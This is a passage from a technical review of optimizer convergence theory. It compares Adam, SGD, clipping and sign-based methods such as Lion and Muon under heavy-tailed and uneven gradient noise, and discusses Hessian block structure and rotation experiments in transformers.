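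Yu and colleagues cite this result as showing that SGD diverges under heavy-tailed noise, but that claim is too strong for this example. With a learning rate of 1/k at step k, x_{k+1} is exactly minus the average of the first k noise values. Its mean square is infinite, but its typical size shrinks as k^(−(p−1)/p), the rate of averaging derived in the previous section. A typical run of SGD therefore approaches the minimum, even though extremely rare runs make the mean square infinite and the usual proof breaks down.

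With norm clipping, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average gradient length falls at the rate

T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)).

They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better exponent for all smooth functions and all noise with a bounded p-th moment. With finite variance, the exponent is 1/4, so making the gradient ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many iterations. The exponent falls to 1/5 for p = 1.5 and 1/8 for p = 1.2, which raises the factor to 100,000 and 100 million.

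This lower bound applies to Adam too, so Adam cannot have a better exponent than clipped SGD under heavy-tailed noise. At most, it could have better constants or depend less on the number of parameters. Experiments also suggest that something besides outliers contributes to the gap between Adam and SGD. Both methods used norm clipping in the earlier comparison of 50-million-parameter GPTs, and the gap was still 0.312.

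### Clipping each coordinate: ACClip

Norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient even when only one entry is an outlier. If a gradient has 100 entries that are normally 1, its length is 10. An outlier of 100 in one entry raises the length to about 100, and clipping back to 10 shrinks the other 99 entries to about 0.1. Clipping each entry separately leaves those 99 at 1.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of clipping on strongly convex functions, which curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. They assume that the size of the gradient in each coordinate i, measured by its p-th moment, is at most B_i. Their error bound for norm clipping includes a factor of d, the number of coordinates, that is absent from their bound for coordinate-wise clipping.

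Part of this difference comes from a loose estimate. The length of a vector is never more than its p-norm (Σ|g_i|^p)^(1/p) when p ≤ 2, and combining this with the paper's theorem on norm clipping removes the factor d. Coordinate-wise clipping then has an advantage of at most a factor of d^(2/p−1), which is 10 for a thousand coordinates at p = 1.5. The advantage disappears at p = 2. Both results are upper bounds, so even this comparison is only suggestive.

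Since the noise in BERT changed during training, a fixed threshold would have been too high or too low much of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed ACClip, which adapts the threshold for each coordinate. It keeps a running average of the p-th power of the gradient's size and uses the p-th root as the threshold for clipping the momentum. It worked best with p = 1, where the threshold is the running average of the absolute gradient.

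In the BERT experiments in "Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?", ordinary clipping sped up SGD but didn't close the gap to Adam, whereas ACClip, which clips each coordinate separately, did better than Adam in both pretraining and fine-tuning. ACClip never enlarges a step, so a coordinate with small gradients still takes small steps, as in SGD. BERT is an old and unusual test, but if the result carries over to other models, Adam's equalizing of step sizes is not essential.

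In the single-outlier example, ACClip with a decay rate of 0.99 would raise its threshold from 1 to 1.99, and the step would be 1.99 times its usual size. The step would then return to its usual size without falling below it. So the long slowdown is a side effect of dividing by √v_t, and limiting the step another way avoids it.

### Sign-based methods reach the best rate

SignSGD with momentum moves each coordinate by exactly η per step. The overshooting term in the inequality above is then at most ½η²ΣL_i, where L_i bounds the curvature in coordinate i, and this bound is finite for any noise. Progress depends instead on how often the sign of m_t is wrong.

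If m_t has the right sign in coordinate i, the step reduces the loss by about η|∇_i f|. If it has the wrong sign, the loss rises by about that much, and the error |m_{t,i} − ∇_i f| must be at least |∇_i f|. In both cases the reduction is at least η(|∇_i f| − 2|m_{t,i} − ∇_i f|). This bound depends on the average size of the error, not its square, and that average is finite whenever p > 1.

From this, Yu and colleagues bound the average gradient, measured as the sum of its absolute entries. Leaving out constant factors, the bound has three terms:

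Δ/(ηT) + ηL/(1 − β) + σ(1 − β)^((p−1)/p)

Δ is how far the loss starts above its lowest possible value, and L and σ are now the curvature and noise bounds summed over coordinates. The first term is large if the steps are too short to cover that distance in T iterations. The second arises because momentum averages gradients from about 1/(1 − β) iterations, during which the true gradient changes. The third is the noise left after averaging.

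Setting η so that the first two terms are equal makes each of them √(ΔL/((1 − β)T)). Equating this with the noise term gives 1 − β proportional to T^(−p/(3p−2)), and all three terms then shrink as T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), which is the best possible rate. The value of 1 − β is proportional to T^(−3/5) at p = 1.5 and to T^(−1/2) for finite variance, so heavier tails require longer averaging.

Yu and colleagues prove this rate for SignSGD with momentum, Lion, Muon and Muonlight, a version of Muon with weight decay and a different form of momentum. For the two Muon methods, they assume exact orthogonalization and measure the gradient by the sum of its singular values. Their theorems also allow noise that grows with the gradient, as they observed in nanoGPT, provided the batch is large enough. If a single example's noise can be as large as the gradient (c_i = 1 in the notation of the previous section),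 the theorem for SignSGD requires at least 8,192 examples at p = 2 and about 741,000 at p = 1.5. These batch sizes are sufficient in the worst case, and smaller ones may well be enough in practice.

They present the theorems as a justification for preferring Lion and Muon to AdamW. But when that paper appeared in February 2026, no comparable theorem existed for AdamW, favorable or unfavorable, so the comparison was still incomplete.

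### Why the same proof fails for Adam

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues posed as an open problem whether AdamW reaches the same rate under the same assumptions or whether there is a counterexample. They treat AdamW without weight decay as the core case and give three partial results, including the example above in which the sign points the wrong way on average.

Adam's step in coordinate i is η a_i times the sign of m_{t,i}, where a_i = |m_{t,i}|/(√v_{t,i} + ε). For SignSGD, a_i is always 1. On the positive side, Yu and colleagues prove that the weighted sum Σ a_i|∇_i f| falls at the best rate when β1 = β2. However, this sum can be small because the weights are small, even if the gradient is still large. This happens after an outlier. In the example with β2 = 0.95, the weight fell to about 0.14 while the gradient stayed at 1.

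The remaining result describes a case where the problem persists. The loss is a function of one parameter and slopes steadily downward over a long stretch, which they call a corridor. Rare outlier gradients point the wrong way, and small errors in the right direction balance them. Outliers occur just often enough that v_t nearly always includes a recent one.

For example, suppose the slope is 1, β2 = 0.999, and one gradient estimate in a thousand is −999 while the others are about 2, so that the average is 1. Then √v_t is typically about 30, and between outliers Adam moves by roughly 6% of its learning rate per step. SignSGD with momentum moves by the full learning rate, in the right direction except for about 40 iterations after each outlier. For some choices of learning rate and memory, Adam is still in the corridor after T iterations, and its average gradient is larger than the best convergence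 rate allows.

Yu and colleagues point out that this isn't a lower bound for all settings of Adam, because with a higher learning rate Adam would get through the corridor sooner. Their construction also sets ε to zero, which turned out to matter.

### Partial answers for Adam and its relatives

Earlier work suggested that Adam's denominator does not fully replace clipping. According to Yu and colleagues, *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues, 2025) proved that Adam and AdaGrad can converge poorly in high probability under heavy-tailed noise and that clipping corrects this. A high-probability guarantee covers all but a small fraction of runs, so it is sensitive to rare failures that an average over runs can hide. The Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm in the title are variants that divide the whole gradient by a single number.

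AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its denominator never shrinks. This makes it easier to analyse. In May 2026, Liu proved a rate for the coordinate-wise version when p > 4/3, in a paper titled *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*

Liu followed in June with a theorem for Adam itself, including its usual per-coordinate denominator and bias correction. It requires p > 4/3 and β1 = β2, and it covers non-smooth losses such as |x|. The slope of |x| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so the length of the gradient doesn't measure progress. The theorem therefore uses a relaxed measure, which is small if the gradients at a tight cluster of points around x nearly cancel. The rate is T^(−2/13) for finite variance and T^(−2/33) for p = 1.5.

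The theorem also requires multiplying each learning rate by an independent random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which people don't do when training language models. Liu calls this random scaling a limitation that the current proof method seems unable to avoid.

Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, obtains the same exponents for what the paper calls vector-form Adam. In this version, v_t is a running average of the squared length of the whole gradient, so every coordinate has the same denominator and the ratio between the steps of two coordinates is the same as in SGD with momentum. The theorem therefore covers the limit on the total step but not per-coordinate scaling, which distinguishes Adam in practice. Pang says the result extends to coordinate-wise versions but omits the details.

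Explicit clipping also improves Pang's bound. With finite variance, the bound for unclipped Adam requires about 3 million times as many iterations for a tenfold improvement in the relaxed measure. Clipping the update to a known radius reduces that factor to about 3,200, which corresponds to the best possible exponent for such losses. The clipped version also works for every p above 1. Pang leaves open whether a better proof could give unclipped Adam an equally good bound.

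Oowada and Iiduka return to measuring gradients by their ordinary length. They assume that the gradient changes between two points by at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power h, where h = 1 is the usual smoothness and smaller values allow sharper bends. Their theorem requires 1 + h ≤ p. When h = 1, p must be 2, so they note that the theorem doesn't cover infinite variance for losses that are smooth in the usual sense.

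The restriction is less severe if the gradient is bounded everywhere by some G. Between two points, the gradient then changes by at most L times the distance and also by at most 2G, so it changes by at most (2G)^(1−h) (L × distance)^h for any h between 0 and 1. Such a loss meets the condition with a smaller h, but the rate is slower. For p = 1.5 and h = 0.5, the theorem gives about T^(−1/10), half the best exponent. The theorem also requires β1 to fall to zero and β2 to rise to 1 during training, which is not how people run Adam.

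### A separate ε for each coordinate

Kim and Fan (2026) give the most direct answer to the open problem in *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They noticed that Adam has a separate v_t for each coordinate but adds the same ε to every denominator. They treat the case where there is no weight decay and the noise bounds σ_i don't grow with the gradient.

In their version, coordinate i has its own constant:

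ε_i = (1 − β2)^(−(2−p)/(2p)) × max{σ_i, (L_i/L)σ}

As before, L and σ are the sums of the L_i and σ_i. The constant is larger where the noise or the curvature is larger. With these constants and a suitable learning rate, Adam reaches the best rate, T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), for 1 < p ≤ 2, with no extra factor for the number of parameters.

The proof makes precise the popular argument that Adam's scaling protects against outliers. It splits the noise at the size ε_i/√(1 − β2). Below this size the noise has a finite variance, so the usual methods work. When the noise is above this size and also more than twice as large as the true gradient, it makes Adam's denominator at least √(1 − β2)/2 times the size of the noise. Dividing by part of the denominator then replaces the square of the noise with its p-th power, which has a finite mean.

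To account for the slowdown after an outlier, the proof also bounds the average of the denominators D_i = √v_i + ε_i over the run by the order of the ε_i, though individual denominators may still be large. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of the average gradient norm is at most the average of Σ(∇_i f)²/D_i times the average of ΣD_i. For p = 1.5, these two averages are of order T^(−1/2) and T^(1/10). Their product is of order T^(−2/5), so the average gradient norm is at most of order T^(−1/5).

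The corridor has only one parameter, so a separate ε is the same as a shared one, and the theorem applies. Adam can therefore overcome that obstacle with a suitable ε and learning rate.

These constants are very different from the usual 10⁻⁸. At p = 1.5 and β2 = 0.999, ε_i is at least 3.2 times the noise bound σ_i. The theorem thus describes a method in which someone has already set each coordinate's scale using its known noise and curvature, and v_t mainly guards against outliers. It does not show that v_t can find the right scales by itself.

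For p below 2, Kim and Fan prove a lower bound of order T^(−(p−1)/(2p)) when all coordinates share the same learning rate, β1, β2 and ε. The bound holds for every rule that sets these values from past gradients. At p = 1.5, the rate is T^(−1/6), compared with T^(−1/5) with separate constants.

The problem behind this bound has one control coordinate and many pairs of coordinates. The control coordinate almost always receives a small gradient with the wrong sign. A rare, huge gradient with the correct sign balances these on average, but in at least 7 out of 8 runs it never appears. In each pair, one coordinate, chosen at random, receives a positive gradient and the other receives a slightly smaller negative one, so both coordinates' gradients are noisy but correct on average.

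The observed gradients are about equally large in every coordinate, so v_t can't distinguish the two kinds of coordinate. Adam takes full steps where gradients agree, and here they agree only in the control coordinate, where they point the wrong way. Its steps in the pairs are much smaller on average. The two effects cancel, and the gradient stays large for the whole run. SignSGD with enough momentum does better because it takes full steps in the pairs as well. A separate ε_i solves the problem by slowing down the control coordinate, but only because σ_i already accounts for the huge value that hasn't yet occurred.

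The number of coordinates in this problem grows slowly with T. At p = 1.5, a million iterations require 201 coordinates, far fewer than any language model has. If the number of coordinates d is fixed instead, a shared ε reaches the best exponent, but Kim and Fan's bound then contains d as a factor, which makes it useless for a model with millions of parameters.

The difference between the exponents is also small in practice. T^(−1/6) and T^(−1/5) differ by a factor of T^(1/30), which is about 1.6 after a million iterations. The constants in the bounds could easily outweigh this. So the result answers a theoretical question about what shared settings can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that AdamW will perform visibly worse.

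The table compares the exponents at p = 1.5, where a larger exponent means faster convergence.

| Source | Method | Main conditions | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SGD with norm clipping | Smooth loss | 1/5 |
| Yu and colleagues | SignSGD, Lion, Muon | Smooth loss; noise may grow with the gradient | 1/5 |
| Kim and Fan | Adam, separate ε | Smooth loss; known noise and curvature in each coordinate | 1/5 |
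| Kim and Fan | Adam, shared ε | Dimension may grow with T | At most 1/6 |
| Oowada and Iiduka | Adam | h ≤ 0.5; β1 falls to zero | 1/10 |
| Liu | Adam | Random learning rates; relaxed measure | 2/33 |
| Pang | Adam, one denominator for all coordinates | Relaxed measure | 2/33 |

The last two rows use a different measure and allow losses that aren't smooth, so their exponents are not directly comparable with the others. Still, the table shows that much of the support for the popular claim comes from sign-based methods. They are the only methods for which per-coordinate steps have been proven to reach the best rate with a single learning rate and shared momentum settings, whatever the number of parameters. For Adam with one shared ε, that claim is false. Adam's step is provably bounded, and Adam provably converges under various special conditions, but no theorem covers AdamW with the constant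 β1, β2 and tiny ε that people use.

Heavy tails alone also do not make a shared ε worse than individual ones. Kim and Fan prove that a shared ε also reaches the best rate, without the factor d, if no coordinate has noise or curvature above a fixed multiple of the average. In their lower bound, Adam has difficulty because heavy tails are combined with coordinates of very unequal scale.

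## Noise and curvature that differ between parameters

SGD can perform poorly even when its gradient noise is not heavy-tailed, because it uses one learning rate for parameters with very different noise and curvature. Adam scales each coordinate separately, which can give each parameter a suitable learning rate, but only under certain conditions.

### Noise scales and curvature scales

Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, gave each coordinate i two constants. The noise scale σ_i is an upper limit on the standard deviation of its gradient noise:

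E(g_i − ∇_i f)² ≤ σ_i²

The curvature scale L_i limits how far the loss can depart from a straight-line prediction as coordinate i changes:

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ ½ Σ L_i (y_i − x_i)²

A larger batch shrinks every σ_i by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between coordinates unchanged.

Noise is uneven if the σ_i differ widely. Heavy tails concern the shape of the noise, and either property can occur without the other:

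| | Same scale in every coordinate | Very different scales |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Standard deviation 1 everywhere | Standard deviation 1 in 99% of coordinates and 100 in 1% |
| Heavy-tailed | Sizes 1, 4, 16 and so on, each a tenth as likely as the last | The same noise, multiplied by 100 in 1% of coordinates |

Yu and colleagues' noise condition covers all four cases, and Kim and Fan's lower bound for a shared ε relies on the bottom-right case. The arguments below assume finite variance, so they apply to the top row.

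### How noise enters Adam's step

The mean of a squared gradient estimate is the squared true gradient plus the variance of the noise:

E g_i² = (∇_i f)² + σ_i²

Here σ_i is the noise scale for a whole batch. If the distribution of gradients changes little over the period that Adam averages, m_i is close to ∇_i f and v_i is close to this sum. Adam's step in coordinate i is then about

η × sign(∇_i f) / √(1 + σ_i²/(∇_i f)²).

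*Dissecting Adam* separates Adam's update into its sign, which gives the direction, and a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the step where noise is large relative to the gradient.

When β1 = β2 = β, the formula holds exactly if m_t replaces the true gradient and v_t − m_t² replaces the variance, as *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) points out. Substituting the update rules gives

v_t − m_t² = β(v_{t−1} − m_{t−1}²) + β(1 − β)(g_t − m_{t−1})².

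The left-hand side is thus β times a running average of the squared differences between each new gradient and the previous average, which is a natural estimate of variance.

Shrinking the step makes sense because the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong. If ρ is the probability that it is right, multiplying the sign by 2ρ − 1 minimizes the expected squared distance from the true sign. *Dissecting Adam* shows that Adam's factor comes close to this for Gaussian noise:

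| Noise relative to gradient | Probability of the right sign | Best factor | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The match holds for the sign of a single gradient estimate, but Adam uses the sign of m_t, which is more reliable. The factor also describes average movement better than individual steps. With β1 = 0.9, the noise left in m_t has a standard deviation of about 0.23σ_i. If the noise in a coordinate is ten times the gradient, Adam moves in the right direction by an average of about 10% of the learning rate per step, but individual steps have a standard deviation of about 23% of the learning rate. That standard deviation would be about the same if the noise were a thousand times the gradient.

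An experiment in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) casts doubt on how much the factor matters. A variant of Adam that kept the sign of m_t in each coordinate but shuffled the factors randomly among coordinates performed very similarly to ordinary Adam. If noise dominates nearly everywhere, the factors vary similarly across coordinates, so shuffling them would have little effect. Removing each coordinate's gradient scale, which the variant still does, seems to matter more than giving reliable coordinates longer steps.

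### When scaling by noise helps and when it hurts

Consider f = ½(100x² + y²), with Gaussian gradient noise of standard deviation 10 for x and 1 for y. At learning rate η, each step of SGD without momentum multiplies the average x by 1 − 100η and the average y by 1 − η. SGD is unstable above η = 0.02, and at that rate the average y shrinks by only 2% per step.

The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100 here. At the best shared learning rate, 2/101, the average distance from the minimum shrinks to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of its previous value at each step.

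Near the minimum, where noise dominates the gradient, √v_i is about σ_i. Adam then acts like SGD with a learning rate of η/10 for x and η for y. This is equivalent to changing the curvatures to 100/10 = 10 and 1/1 = 1, so the condition number falls to 10. The table shows the number of steps needed to shrink the average distance by a factor of 1,000, at the best learning rate in each case.

| Scaling | Noise in x | Noise in y | Curvatures after scaling | Condition number | Steps |
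|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | 100 and 1 | 100 | 346 |
| By noise | 10 | 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 | 35 |
| By noise | 100 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By noise | 1 | 1 | 100 and 1 | 100 | 346 |
| By noise | 1 | 10 | 100 and 0.1 | 1,000 | 3,454 |

In the last row, the flat direction is the noisy one. Scaling lowers its learning rate further, so convergence takes ten times as long as with SGD. Scaling by noise therefore helps only if noise tends to be larger where curvature is larger. Near a minimum, noise and curvature are linked in this way under assumptions made in the argument about Newton's method.

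The averages in the table leave out the random movement that noise causes around the minimum. At small learning rates, coordinate i adds about η_iσ_i²/4 to the expected loss, where η_i is its own learning rate. With noise of 10 and 1:

- a shared rate η adds η(100 + 1)/4, or about 25η;
- rates of c/σ_i add c(10 + 1)/4, or about 2.75c.

For the same added loss, c can be 9.2 times as large as η. Since y is the slowest coordinate and its learning rate is c, the scaled method approaches the minimum about nine times as fast.

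Swapping the two noise levels leaves both totals unchanged but makes y's learning rate c/10. The scaled method is only about 8% slower than SGD, which also has to lower its learning rate because of the noise in y. The tenfold penalty in the table applies when stability, not noise, limits the learning rate.

### Sparse noise and dense gradients

With millions of coordinates, the comparison between SGD and sign-based methods depends on two ways of measuring a vector's size. The ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the ℓ2 norm ‖v‖₂ is its ordinary length. For a vector with d entries, Bernstein and colleagues define the density

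φ(v) = ‖v‖₁² / (d‖v‖₂²).

The density is 1 if all entries have the same size and 1/d if only one is nonzero. The uneven Gaussian noise described earlier, with 1% of the scales at 100 and the rest at 1, has a density of about 0.04.

The two norms appear because noise affects the methods differently. SGD's overshooting term contains the mean of ‖g‖₂², to which noise contributes Σσ_i², so a few very noisy coordinates can dominate it. For SignSGD, Bernstein and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong sign is at most σ_i/|∇_i f|. A wrong sign reduces progress by 2η|∇_i f| compared with a right one, so the expected reduction is at most 2ησ_i in each coordinate, or 2η‖σ‖₁ in total.

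They then convert their bound for SignSGD to the measure usual for SGD. Apart from constants, its noise term is

R2 = φ(σ)/φ(∇f)

times the noise term in SGD's bound. If every coordinate has an equally large gradient and the noise has density 0.04, R2 is 0.04 and the comparison favors SignSGD. If the gradient is just as sparse as the noise, R2 is 1 and the noise gives neither method an advantage. Even noise with a sparse gradient favors SGD, because SignSGD then takes full steps in many coordinates where it has little to gain.

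A similar ratio for curvature, R1 = √φ(L)/φ(∇f), is harder to interpret. Bernstein and colleagues warn that their bound for SGD is too pessimistic when curvature is sparse, so they treat a large R1 as evidence against SignSGD but not a small R1 as evidence for it. They also trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found that gradients and noise were both dense, which is consistent with SignSGD and SGD training image models at similar speeds.

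### A proven separation under finite variance

*When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares an upper bound for SignSGD with a lower bound for SGD. Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one method is faster, because the larger bound may be loose. Neither method has momentum, and SGD's learning rate is constant.

They assume that

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ ½ L_∞ max_i (y_i − x_i)².

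This condition, called ℓ∞-smoothness, follows from the coordinate-wise one with L_∞ = ΣL_i. They measure progress by ‖∇f‖₁. To bring it down to ε from a loss Δ above the lowest possible value, the methods need the following numbers of examples, up to constants:

- SignSGD: at most L_∞Δ/ε² + ‖σ‖₁²L_∞Δ/ε⁴;
- SGD, in the worst case: at least d L_∞Δ/ε² + χ(σ)‖σ‖₁²L_∞Δ/ε⁴.

The coefficient χ(σ) = d‖σ‖₂²/‖σ‖₁² is 1/φ(σ). It is 1 when the noise is spread evenly across coordinates and d when all of it is in a single coordinate. For the Gaussian noise with 1% of its scales at 100, it is about 25 regardless of how many parameters the model has. The noise term therefore differs by the full factor of d only when the noise is extremely concentrated.

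The factor of d in the first term arises even without noise. Suppose one steep coordinate has nearly all the curvature, and the gradient is ε/d in every coordinate. SGD's learning rate can't exceed 2/L_∞, so a step lowers the loss by at most about (2/L_∞) × d(ε/d)² = 2ε²/(dL_∞). SignSGD moves every coordinate by η and lowers the loss by at least ηε − ½L_∞η², which is ε²/(2L_∞) at the best η. Dividing Δ by each of these decreases shows that SGD needs more steps by a factor of d, apart from a constant.

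The separation also depends on how one measures gradients, noise and curvature. If they are measured by ordinary length, SGD already has the best worst-case rate that any method using only gradients can achieve when the noise has finite variance. The lower bound does not imply that SGD is slow on every loss with sparse noise.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the two terms with two quadratics. The first has no noise and 5,000 coordinates, with a curvature of 1,000 in the first coordinate and 1 in the others. The second has 100 coordinates of equal curvature, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100 in only one gradient entry. SignSGD beat SGD on both, so either uneven curvature or uneven noise can favor SignSGD on its own, and the noise doesn't have to be heavy-tailed.

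### Curvature in blocks of a transformer

In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured curvature in networks that were small for the time. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. The distribution of all the eigenvalues looked much the same in transformers as in convolutional networks, even though SGD does well only on convolutional networks.

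Differences appeared once they treated the Hessian block by block. A block is one group of parameters, such as the embedding layer or the query matrix of an attention layer. They compared the eigenvalue distributions of every pair of blocks at the start of training, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and averaged the results:

| Model | Average distance between blocks |
|---|---|
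| ResNet18 and VGG16, convolutional networks | About 0.1 each |
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention | 34.9 |
| BERT, 40 million parameters | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 83.2 |
| ViT-base, an image transformer | 286.4 |

The standard Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed 1, so these values must be on another scale, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. The gap between SGD and Adam widened as the distance grew. MLP-Mixer has both a large distance and a wide gap without using attention, so attention isn't necessary for either. When fine-tuning the pretrained GPT-2, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss.

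Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of rearranging curvatures without changing their values. They divided nine eigenvalues (1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000) among three blocks of a quadratic. When each block held similar values, as in {1, 2, 3}, full-batch gradient descent did much worse than Adam. When each block held small, medium and large values, as in {1, 99, 4,998}, the two methods performed similarly. Both versions have a condition number of 5,000 and no noise.

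In their theorem for quadratics, Adam's convergence depends on the largest condition number within a block, multiplied by a factor r, instead of on the overall condition number. The theorem covers Adam with β1 = 0 and a denominator fixed at the size of the first gradient, and r depends on how closely that gradient matches the curvature. In simulations of the grouped quadratic, r was at most 1,000 about two-thirds of the time, so they conclude that Adam could be five times as fast. That conclusion treats the condition number within each block as about 1, but it is 3 for the block {1, 2, 3}, which reduces the guaranteed speedup to only about 1.7.

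Within each block, Adam's scaling worsened the conditioning, raising the condition numbers by average factors of about 7, 19 and 19. Adam gained by using different learning rates for different blocks, which a method with a single rate for each block could also do.

*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) finds similar Hessian structure in transformers and fully connected networks, but does not check whether convolutional networks share it. This is a caveat to the comparison with convolutional networks, because separate blocks describe the curvature well only if the Hessian entries that link different blocks are small.

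### Gradient sizes and gradient noise

Measuring curvature takes a lot of computation. In *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, Tomihari and Sato (2025) therefore measured the length of the gradient in each block of RoBERTa-Base, a variant of BERT, and ResNet18. Gradient lengths varied much more between blocks in RoBERTa, where they were smaller near the input than near the output.

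The Gini coefficient summarizes the differences between parameters. It is 0 if all values are equal and approaches 1 if a few values account for nearly all of the total. Pretrained RoBERTa had a coefficient of 0.944 on RTE, a task of judging whether one text follows from another.

Part of the unevenness comes from where the model applies layer normalization, which rescales the values at each position in the text. RoBERTa uses Post-LN, which normalizes after adding a layer's output to its input. GPT-2 uses Pre-LN, which normalizes before the layer, so part of the gradient bypasses normalization on its way back through the network. With random initial parameters, the coefficient was 0.941 for Post-LN and 0.880 for Pre-LN, so gradients were very uneven in both designs.

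Uneven gradients harm SGD most when the largest ones lie in the most sharply curved blocks. Tomihari and Sato's bounds on the number of steps contain a weighted average of the blocks' curvatures. The SGD bound weights each block by its share of the squared gradient length, while the SignSGD bound uses its share of the parameters. Suppose 1% of the parameters have a curvature of 100 and 90% of the squared gradient length, and the rest have a curvature of 1. The average is then 90.1 for SGD and 1.99 for SignSGD. In RoBERTa, blocks with larger gradients tended to have higher curvature, but blocks with more parameters did not. The bounds for SGD and SignSGD are again upper bounds, and they measure progress by different norms.

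In fine-tuning with gradient clipping, SGD was much slower than Adam on RTE but reached similar final losses on some other language tasks. SignSGD with a suitable learning-rate schedule matched Adam on RTE. RTE's two labels are almost equally common, so label imbalance cannot explain why SGD was much slower there.

Neither block lengths nor curvatures reveal σ_i. Tao and colleagues measured the noise itself in nanoGPT, a LLaMA model and ResNet-20, using 10,000 batch gradients at each of five checkpoints. At every checkpoint of the SGD runs, χ was larger in the two language models than in ResNet-20, and largest in LLaMA. They also report final training losses, averaged over three runs:

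| Model | SGD | SignSGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| nanoGPT | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA | 6.74 | 4.38 | 3.53 |

The pattern fits the theory, since SignSGD outperforms SGD only where noise is more uneven. But the gap of 2.26 between SGD and SignSGD on nanoGPT is about seven times the tuned Adam–SGD gap of 0.312 on the 50-million-parameter GPT, so much of it may reflect the training setup. The direction of cause is also uncertain. After initialization, χ was higher in the language models trained with SGD than in those trained with SignSGD or Muon, so slow training may itself keep a model in regions where noise is more uneven.

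### Rotating the parameter space

All these scales depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the quadratic ½(100x² + y²) by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2, in which

f = ½(50.5u² + 50.5w² + 99uw).

Both coordinates now have a curvature of 50.5. With the original noise of 10 and 1, both also have a noise scale of √50.5, or about 7.1. Dividing both coordinates by the same number leaves the condition number at 100, so the benefit of scaling disappears. SGD follows the same path as before, only rotated.

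*Dissecting Adam* reports a similar effect on quadratics with 100 coordinates, where 90% of the curvatures were between 0 and 1 and the rest were between 30 and 60. SignSGD clearly beat SGD when the principal directions lined up with the axes, but the two performed about equally after a random rotation.

If Adam's success on transformers depends on the choice of axes, then quantities unaffected by rotation, such as the total variance or the overall condition number, can't fully explain its advantage. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) tested for this dependence in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. At each step they rotated the gradient, let Adam compute its update, and rotated the update back. A full rotation matrix for millions of parameters would be too large, so they shuffled the coordinates and rotated them in smaller groups.

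Rotating all parameters together slowed Adam's training by 16% on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% on a small image transformer, but made little difference on ResNet-50. Rotation also made Adam's second moments more alike across coordinates, so there was less to gain from giving each coordinate its own learning rate.

Rotations within single layers did less harm. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same output neuron did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2. This agrees with the evidence from quadratics that Adam benefits more from differences between groups of parameters than from differences within them. Maes and colleagues also took the axes from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient matrix, which finds its principal directions, and updated them every 200 steps. Adam trained GPT-2 faster with these axes than with the standard ones.

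Randomly rotating all parameters slows Adam by only 16% on GPT-2, so some of its advantage over SGD may come from properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the limit on the length of the whole step. If the advantage came entirely from uneven scales along the standard axes, the rotation should make Adam perform about as badly as SGD, which would probably need far more than 16% extra training to match unrotated Adam.

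Maes and colleagues also tested whether common assumptions about the axes predict these results on GPT-2. Global rotation reduced the largest entry in any gradient from 0.883 to 0.015. According to theories that assume a bound on this entry, the reduction should have helped Adam. The Hessian's largest entries linked weights of the same neuron. But in the direction of Adam's updates, the many small entries linking different layers changed the gradient about 16 times as much as those linking different neurons in the same layer. This weakens explanations that treat blocks as independent.

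The sum of the absolute values of all Hessian entries, a stand-in for the constant L_∞ in the theorem of Tao and colleagues, matched Adam's performance most closely. It rose under global rotation, which slowed Adam, and fell with the axes from the singular value decomposition, which sped Adam up. But it also rose when Maes and colleagues rotated the weights within each output neuron, which slightly improved Adam's performance.

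## Rare words as a cause of uneven gradients

A transformer's gradients may be uneven across its parameters partly because of the text it learns from. Natural languages approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Tokens follow a similar pattern. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that obeyed the law exactly, the most common token would make up 8.8% of the text, the top 100 about 46%, and the other 49,900 about 54%.

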